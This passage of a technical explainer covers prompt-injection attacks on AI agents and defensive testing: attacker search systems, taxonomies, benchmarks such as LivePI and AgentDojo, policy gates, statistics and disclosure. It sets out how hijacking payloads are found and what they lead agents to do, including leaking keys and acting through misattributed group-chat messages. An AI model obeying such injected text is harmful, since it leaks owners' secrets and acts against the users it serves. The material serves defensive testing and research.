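Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to the whole run. An agent that obeys the attacker scores zero, and so does one that ignores him but then abandons the user's task. PIPETTE adds a score for each token:

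token score = log(p₊ / p₋)

Here p₊ is the token's probability when the model has been told to ignore the payload, and p₋ is the token's probability when the model has been told to follow it. A positive score marks a token that helps the user's task. The developer can calculate the score only in training, when they know which text is the payload.

An ablation on Qwen3-4B separates these contributions. ChatInject succeeded in 46.2% of cases against the untrained model and 3.6% after training with one score per run. Adding the two questions lowered this to 2.4%, and adding the token scores lowered it to 1.4%. The questions had a larger effect on useful work, raising the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 45.5% to 56.9%. With the token scores as well, the model completed 65.0% of tasks without an attack, slightly more than the 61.9% it completed before training. ChatInject succeeded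 even less often against PromptGuard, a filter (0.2%), but PromptGuard's agent completed only 16.2% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 58.1% for PIPETTE's agent.

### What 40 tasks can show

He and colleagues also ran the complete system on larger models. The evolutionary search, which had up to 248 attempts per task, gave these results:

| Model | No added training | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after PIPETTE |
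|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 (MetaSecAlign) | 1 of 40 | 40.2%, 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 12 of 40 (SecOPD) | 2 of 40 | 93.8%, 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | 50.5%, 49.5% |

The drops on the two larger models are too big to be luck, but the exact rates are much less certain. Four successes in 40 are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. The 40 tasks also aren't a random sample. The researchers chose tasks in which fixed attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the test is harder than average for that model, though not necessarily for the others.

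The attacker was also fairly weak. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote its payloads, and Hofer and colleagues found that a better payload writer can multiply the success rate. The search's instructions didn't mention PIPETTE either. An attacker who knew about the two questions could try to make the harmful action look like part of the user's request.

### Attackers and defenders that change together

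PIPETTE collects all its attacks from the original model before training the defender, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only afterwards. *CoDeL* works in rounds, each time searching for attacks that still work on the current defender and then training the defender on them. The search favours attacks that the defender detects late, and gradually drops those the defender has learned to refuse. *CoDeL* reports that this reduced the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%.

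Even then, the defender may learn little from the most successful attack. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and the defender together. The defender gets 1 point for staying safe and 1 for doing the legitimate work, and loses a point for each failure. The attacker's reward is the defender's average score with the sign reversed. If the defender attempts a task four times and fails at both each time, the attacker gets 2, the highest possible reward. But the defender's scores are all −2, so it has no better attempt to learn from. If two attempts score 2 and two score −2, the attacker gets 0, but the defender can learn what the good attempts had in common.

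AgentSafeEvo therefore gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's scores vary. The researchers hypothesize that this keeps both sides improving.

### AutoPI counts techniques as well as successes

AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis also published in November 2026, is an attacker built to produce varied attacks. They report its success rate per scenario and its coverage, the share of known techniques that work against the target in at least one scenario. An attacker that breaks 100 scenarios with one technique has a high success rate but very low coverage.

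The known techniques come from PIAtlas, a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis introduced in *SoK* (2026). It sorts payloads into six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques by how attackers construct the text, regardless of their goal or where they put the text. AutoPI's copy has one more sub-technique. A fixed list lets testers compare attackers, and it prevents a change of capital letters from counting as a new technique.

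For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a known payload. A language model then writes one payload for each of the 132 sub-techniques, and revises each failure up to three times using a judging model's feedback. That allows 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts, though AutoPI stops at the first success. It can also skip the sweep and spend its attempts revising the known payload. On AgentDojo, with an agent running Qwen3.6-35B, the results were:

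| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweeping the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, revising one known payload | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner, which learns a library of strategies first | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 |

Climbing the Hill broke the most scenarios, and over 99% of its successes shared one technique.

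The same two people designed the taxonomy and the attacker that follows it, which favours AutoPI. To limit this bias, a separate model labelled every successful payload with the attacker's identity hidden. When they compared 98 successes from each attacker, the sweep's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5. On embedding distance, which doesn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner was level or ahead across all scenarios. The claim that AutoPI had a 20% to 50% higher success rate than its rivals against Claude Haiku 5.5 is also weakly supported. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios where two rivals broke 5, and 6 of 57 where the third broke 4.

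Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a defender on their attacks. Training the same model on equally large collections of attacks with different coverage would show whether wider coverage makes it more robust to unfamiliar attacks. They cite a result showing this for jailbreaks, but neither they nor He and colleagues ran the experiment for prompt injection.

### After the first working payload

JAW's search also favours similar payloads, because it keeps revising its best one and stops when one works. One working payload is enough to prove that a workflow is vulnerable. But if the maintainer responds by training a model on that payload or adding a filter for it, many other payloads may still work.

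A failed search can also mislead a maintainer. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular kind of technique. The general attacker apparently used its attempts on other techniques. A maintainer whose search finds nothing should therefore check which techniques it tried. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered.

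She needs her tests to cover more than varied wording. PIAtlas leaves out the attacker's goal and where he puts the payload, so 34 techniques aimed at the bug-report agent's public comments would not test a second tool that could also publish the key.

Limits enforced in code depend less on which techniques the tester thought of. Damianakis and Psounis took one working payload from each of 351 scenarios and replayed it with a code-level defence in place. It worked again in 7.7% of scenarios with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. They didn't adapt the payloads, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The defences also reduced the agent's completion of ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, much more than Ma and colleagues found for Progent and ROPE. Taking the key away from the bug-report agent would protect the key against all 34 techniques without any such loss.

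## Testing a deployed agent with its own context

Suppose the maintainer has taken the secret key away from her bug-report agent. She can't judge from published success rates whether that was enough, because those rates were measured on agents with different prompts and tools. She can find out by attacking her own agent, and she has an advantage over most attackers because she can look up much of the information about it that they would have to recover.

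### Permission and an isolated copy

Testers need written permission from whoever owns the agent and the accounts it uses. It should specify which systems they may attack, when, and who can stop the test. The maintainer can authorise attacks on her own workflow, but not on the paid service behind the key or on other people's projects, both of which a hijacked agent might reach.

The testers should therefore work on a private copy with new accounts and made-up secrets. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave similar advice to organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend giving an agent as little access as possible, using each test machine only once, and allowing network connections only to approved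 addresses through a monitored gateway.

The maintainer should also check that the isolation works before the first attack. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes how a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the internet. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the agents' attacks reached real organisations. The maintainer can catch such a mistake in a minute by trying to open an unapproved address from the test machine.

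Too much isolation makes a test less informative. A simulated mailbox can show that an agent tried to send a message, but not whether a real mail service would have delivered it. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) therefore tested OpenClaw, an agent that works with its owner's files, messages and online accounts, on a real rented server. They gave it test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, which limited the possible loss. The bug-report agent needs only a private project. In either case, testers should record how the copy differs from the original, because any difference might make an attack work on one and fail on the other.

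### Listing the inputs and finding the weak one

The maintainer next lists all text that an outsider can write and the agent may read, every tool with its real limits, and every place the agent can write to. She should list credentials too. In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, recommends cataloguing an AI system's keys, service accounts and delegated tokens before an incident occurs.

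Listing every input is hard when an agent chooses what to read. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for the inputs that matter. Most attack systems write payloads, but PI-Hunter assumes that malicious text is already somewhere in the agent's sources and writes ordinary user requests that might lead the agent to it.

PI-Hunter first lists the agent's tools and sources, then writes a request for each risky one, such as asking the agent to check its unread email and quote what it finds. A second model reads the record of each run and notes which tool brought in which suspicious text. PI-Hunter uses these notes to revise the request, for example by asking about a longer period. When it finds malicious text, it applies a temporary patch, such as cutting off that source, so that the next requests explore something else. The patches are meant only to direct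 the search, not to serve as permanent defences.

The result is a source paired with the tool that read it. This is more useful than a list of bad sources, because the same mailbox might be dangerous when the agent reads it through a search tool but harmless through a tool that returns only the number of messages.

PI-Hunter found 83% of the compromised sources when the target agent ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and AgentVigil's payloads were hidden in AgentDojo. An attacking agent that explored without these steps found 26%. An ablation on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro measured how much knowing the agent's inputs helps. General requests revealed 19% of the compromised sources, requests written with knowledge of all the sources revealed 35%, and a separate request for each source revealed 48%. So the maintainer should write at least one test request for every input on her list.

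Even the best version missed half of the compromised sources on that model, and about a fifth of the sources it flagged were false alarms. Finding a payload also doesn't show that it can hijack the agent, since an agent may quote a malicious instruction without following it.

A filter makes the results harder to interpret. With PIGuard in place, PI-Hunter found only 30% of the compromised sources. PIGuard may have made some of the others harmless, and PI-Hunter may have missed the rest. It seems better to look for weak inputs with the filter off, then switch it on to measure what it stops. He et al. tested PI-Hunter only on benchmarks, so nobody yet knows how well it works on a live agent.

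### Testing the layers separately and together

If a tester attacks the whole agent and fails, she doesn't know which layer stopped the attack. She can find out by running separate tests and changing only one thing at a time.

| Part | What the tester does | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Sends harmless reports from an account with no rights, then has a maintainer start the agent on one | Which outsiders' text can reach the agent, directly or with a maintainer's unwitting help |
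| Code | Replaces the model's answer with harmful tool calls, as JAW does | What a completely hijacked model could do |
| Model | Sends payloads to the model without the warning | What the trained refusals stop |
| Prompt | Restores the warning and repeats the same payloads | What the warning adds |
| Whole agent | Files the payloads as a stranger would and changes nothing else | Whether an attack reaches its goal |

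The code test should come before the two tests of the model's behaviour. If no permitted sequence of tool calls can do serious harm, the maintainer can tolerate a model that sometimes follows strangers' instructions. If such a sequence exists, the behaviour tests can only estimate how often the harm will happen.

She still needs to test the whole agent, because the layers affect each other. Software may cut a payload in half before the model receives it, or the model may respond to a blocked tool by trying another one.

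Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if two things are true:

success = A × M

A is 1 if the attacker's text influenced the run, and M is 1 if the attacker's goal came about. The first condition excludes leaks that would have happened without an attack. For M, the researchers checked for real effects if the goal involved any, such as a sent email, a wallet transaction or a changed security setting. They also used GPT-5.3 as a judge, and acknowledge that it may be biased because one of the tested models is from the same family.

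The TechRadar contributor recommends taking the evidence from logs that the agent can't edit, kept by the system that received the action. For the bug-report agent, that means the comments on the project page and the traffic at the gateway.

Somebody should also read the records of the runs, because a run can succeed or fail for reasons the test wasn't meant to measure. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, read transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task by finding a published solution online. In a hijacking test, the payload may fail because the workflow crashed before the agent read the report, not because the agent resisted it. The testers should leave such runs out of the success rate and repeat them.

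### What to tell the testers

The maintainer will learn more from two groups of testers than from one, if one group gets only what a stranger can find out about the agent, the other gets everything she knows about it, and both get the same number of attempts.

A company could have three groups of testers attack its private agent in the same 20 scenarios. The first group has only public information. The second also has the system prompt, the list of tools and a description of the defences. The third has all of this and can practise on a copy of the agent while watching its tool calls. In this invented example, the first group succeeds in 1 scenario, the second in 4 and the third in 12.

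If the company published only the first figure, its agent would appear to resist 95% of attacks. The other two figures show how much this resistance depends on attackers knowing little about the agent. The rise from 1 success to 4 suggests how much a leaked prompt would help attackers, and the rise from 4 to 12 suggests how much practice helps them. If the company later removes a dangerous permission, the third group's successes should fall as well. If only the first group's successes fall, the repair probably just made the agent harder to understand.

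CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much attackers can gain by preparing for their target. CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, where the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model using one set of office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on other office tasks held back for testing. The model dates from October 2024, so these rates don't describe current agents.

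The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and chat environments, though nobody had adapted them for these. In that test, preparing for the model was enough, even without detailed knowledge of the environment. A company that builds a private agent on a publicly available model should therefore assume that attackers can prepare for the model in advance.

Testers can save time by starting with old payloads that once beat a very robust model, though they still need to revise them for the agent they are testing. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an analysis of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, found that attacks that had beaten robust models often worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. This may partly explain why the payloads that Hofer and colleagues developed on a small Qwen model failed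 against GPT-5 and Claude.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the testers make 60 attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The clean result is therefore compatible with a true success rate as high as about 5%. At that rate, a stranger who made another 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean attempts, so 300 clean attempts would lower it to about 1%.

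Very low rates can still matter if an attacker has many tries. At 0.05% per attempt, the rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A tester would need about 6,000 attempts without a successful attack to show that a rate is below 0.05%. The 39% only illustrates the arithmetic. It isn't a forecast for Sol, because GPT-Red's queries weren't independent, as it learned from earlier ones.

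In most real tests, the attempts are not independent. If the 60 attempts are 12 payloads repeated five times each, and a given payload either always works or never does, the testers have made only 12 independent attempts. Twelve failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. Small changes of wording don't add much independence if the payloads all rely on the same trick.

Some goals are also harder to reach than others. CAISI tried five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all fail. Even a 10% chance per attempt would lead to at least one success 93% of the time. The attacks must therefore have failed on nearly every attempt for some combinations of task and goal, and succeeded right away for others. CAISI recommends reporting each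 goal separately, partly for this reason and partly because an unwanted but harmless email matters much less than the theft of a user's files.

An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account gets blocked after ten strange reports will do worse. The maintainer should report how many different payloads, scenarios and goals the attempts covered, so readers can judge how far to trust the limit.

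She should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes. A new model doesn't alter what the code permits, so she can keep the results of the code test but has to rerun the others. A new tool also requires her to update the inventory and repeat the code test. If a provider hosts the model and may update it without notice, she should also repeat the test on a schedule.

Small samples make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. If 6 of 60 attempts succeed before a change and 2 of 60 after it, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in four even if the change had no effect. She should also save the model version, the prompt, the tool settings and the full record of each run. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that AI incidents are hard to reproduce because the same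 conditions can lead to different outputs.

### Turning a finding into a repair

The LivePI benchmark exposed a weakness that its testers could explain only by examining the agent's input context. The benchmark has 169 attacks, 15 of them in group chats, and all 15 succeeded against each of the five models Zhao and colleagues tested. The attacker belonged to the group chat, but their account had never been linked to the agent and couldn't message it privately. The researchers found that OpenClaw's software passed group messages to the model under the same label as the owner's requests, while tool results had a separate label.

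Switching to a better model wouldn't have fixed this. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6, at 10.7% overall (18 of 169). Fifteen of those 18 were the group-chat attacks, and only one came from the 150 attacks hidden in emails, local documents and web pages. For an owner who uses the agent mainly in group chats, the overall rate greatly understates the risk. The fix belongs in the agent's software, which could mark other members' messages as untrusted or start the agent only when its owner writes to it.

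The maintainer of the bug-report agent can work through her own findings in a similar way, beginning with who may start the agent and ending with where it may write.

| What to decide | Possible repair | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start the agent | Keep bug sorting open to strangers, but let only maintainers start more powerful agents | Try to start each agent from an account with no rights |
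| Which credentials it holds | Remove the service key, and issue a short-lived credential that allows only labels and comments | Substitute tool calls that look for other credentials |
| Which tools it needs | Remove the web tool, and limit file reading to the project's public code | Substitute calls that go beyond those limits |
| Where it may write | Check comments for secrets before publication, or have a person approve them | Put a planted secret in a proposed comment |

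The agent should have a credential that nothing else uses. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a proposal to give each agent its own identity within an organisation's systems, instead of having it use shared credentials. The maintainer could then cancel a hijacked agent's access without disabling anything else, and could tell from the logs which actions were the agent's.

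Adding a filter that recognises the payload of a successful attack leaves the underlying weakness in place. The stranger can still start the agent, the agent can still reach the key, and anyone can still read its comments. The filter blocks only one of the texts that might exploit this combination, and a language model can write another in seconds.

A better way to test a repair is to make the tool calls that the payload caused, without using the payload itself. If the software blocks those calls, the new limit will hold against any wording. If it still allows them, the weakness remains, even if the original payload has stopped working. After this test, the testers should run a new search for attacks, because the agent may have another route to the same goal. They can keep the old payload and replay it after later changes, as a quick way to notice if somebody undoes the repair by accident.

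### What a policy gate gains and costs

Sometimes the owner can't remove a permission because the agent needs it. In that case, the owner can defend the agent with a policy gate, which is code that checks each tool call just before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

Zhao and colleagues built such a gate for OpenClaw. Its fixed rules check the tool, the call's inputs and whether the agent has read untrusted text. They might allow a shell command that inspects a local file but stop one that reads a secret. The researchers combined general rules with seven they wrote for this agent's wallet, email, firewall and private files. They also added a filter that looks for suspicious wording in the agent's input and passes its findings to the gate.

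With GPT-5.3-Codex, 46 of the 169 attacks (27.2%) had succeeded without the defence, and none succeeded with it. To measure how often the defence interrupts ordinary work, Zhao and colleagues ran 123 ordinary tasks, in which the agent made 899 tool calls. The gate sent eight calls to a person and blocked one, so it interrupted 1% of calls. A user might notice it more often than that suggests, because the nine interruptions could affect up to nine of the 123 tasks (7%).

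The security result is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers wrote their rules for the kinds of attack in LivePI and then replayed the same attacks, so nobody tried to get around the gate. They acknowledge this and don't claim that the result applies more generally. Most of the attacks reuse ten templates, so it would be misleading to apply the arithmetic above, which gives an upper limit of 1.8% for 0 successes in 169 attempts. To reach 0%, the researchers also count an attack as stopped when the gate refers it to a person. This assumes that the person says no, but someone who has to approve dozens of harmless calls a day may stop reading them.

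*INFUSE* reports a less favourable result for Progent, another rule-based defence, which it adapted to agents that use a shell. LivePI's rules may have done better because people wrote them to protect particular resources, or because the attacks were easier. An owner can find out which by giving testers the rules and asking them to reach the same goals through calls the gate allows.

How much the gate disrupts ordinary work also depends on what the agent does. Many of the tools in the 123 ordinary tasks fell outside the seven special rules, and Zhao and colleagues expect more interruptions where an agent handles more sensitive resources. The maintainer of the bug-report agent could estimate the disruption by running a few hundred old reports through the agent with the gate in place and counting how many it still sorts correctly.

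### Official guidance

The official advice in CAISI's two articles is to report separate results for each goal, adapt attacks to the system under test, try each attack several times, and continue work on shared benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute contributed to both the tests and the analysis of the competition. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more about design than testing, but testers can check whether a system follows his advice to limit what a tricked model can do. OWASP, which publishes lists of common software risks, includes prompt injection as entry LLM01 in its 2025 Top 10 for applications built on language models.

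The October 2026 practices from the three US agencies are more detailed about containment. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them. They also recommend planting canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds, and confirming that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. Much of this advice would suit a modest bug-sorting agent, although "SI" stands for "super intelligence". A recent executive order requires US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

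However, the agencies wrote the practices mainly for incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions without outside encouragement. The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as "instructed", so they don't count a hijacking as a control incident. An agent's owner can use the containment measures but will need another plan for responding to a hijacking, including how to cancel the agent's credentials and whom to tell.

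NIST may issue more guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reported in February 2026 that NIST planned to publish research and guidance on agents. NIST's later workshop report proposes new recommendations on agents and monitoring. All of the US material is voluntary.

### Storing payloads and disclosing flaws

A successful test leaves the maintainer with a text that can hijack her agent, and possibly other people's agents. She shouldn't keep it in the project's ordinary files, where her own coding agent might read it. An encrypted store that only the testers can open is safer, as long as no agent has access to it. When the testers finish, they should also delete payloads from the test accounts and revoke any credentials they created.

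Most people who work on the repair only need to know which input the payload entered through, which tool calls followed, what effect those calls had and which limit would have stopped them. The testers can put this in the main report and give the payload itself only to whoever has to reproduce the attack.

Researchers who publish benchmarks face the same problem on a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues print their example templates with parts removed. They also describe the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which was built from a public competition with 1.8 million submissions. Its creators keep most of it private to prevent misuse and to stop model developers from tuning their models to it. The small public part contains only attacks that don't work on the leading models. However, outsiders can't check results on a private benchmark.

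If the weakness is in the maintainer's own settings, she can fix it and tell anyone whose data the agent may have exposed. If it is in a shared action, a template or the agent itself, other projects probably have it too, and she should report it privately to the developer. A useful report includes the affected version, the settings, the record of the run and evidence of the effect, all from the test copy. Fendley and colleagues reported all their findings to the affected vendors, some of whom then fixed the flaws. The maintainer should also agree a publication date with the developer and ask for an advisory that names the affected versions, so that people who copied the faulty set-up know to change it.
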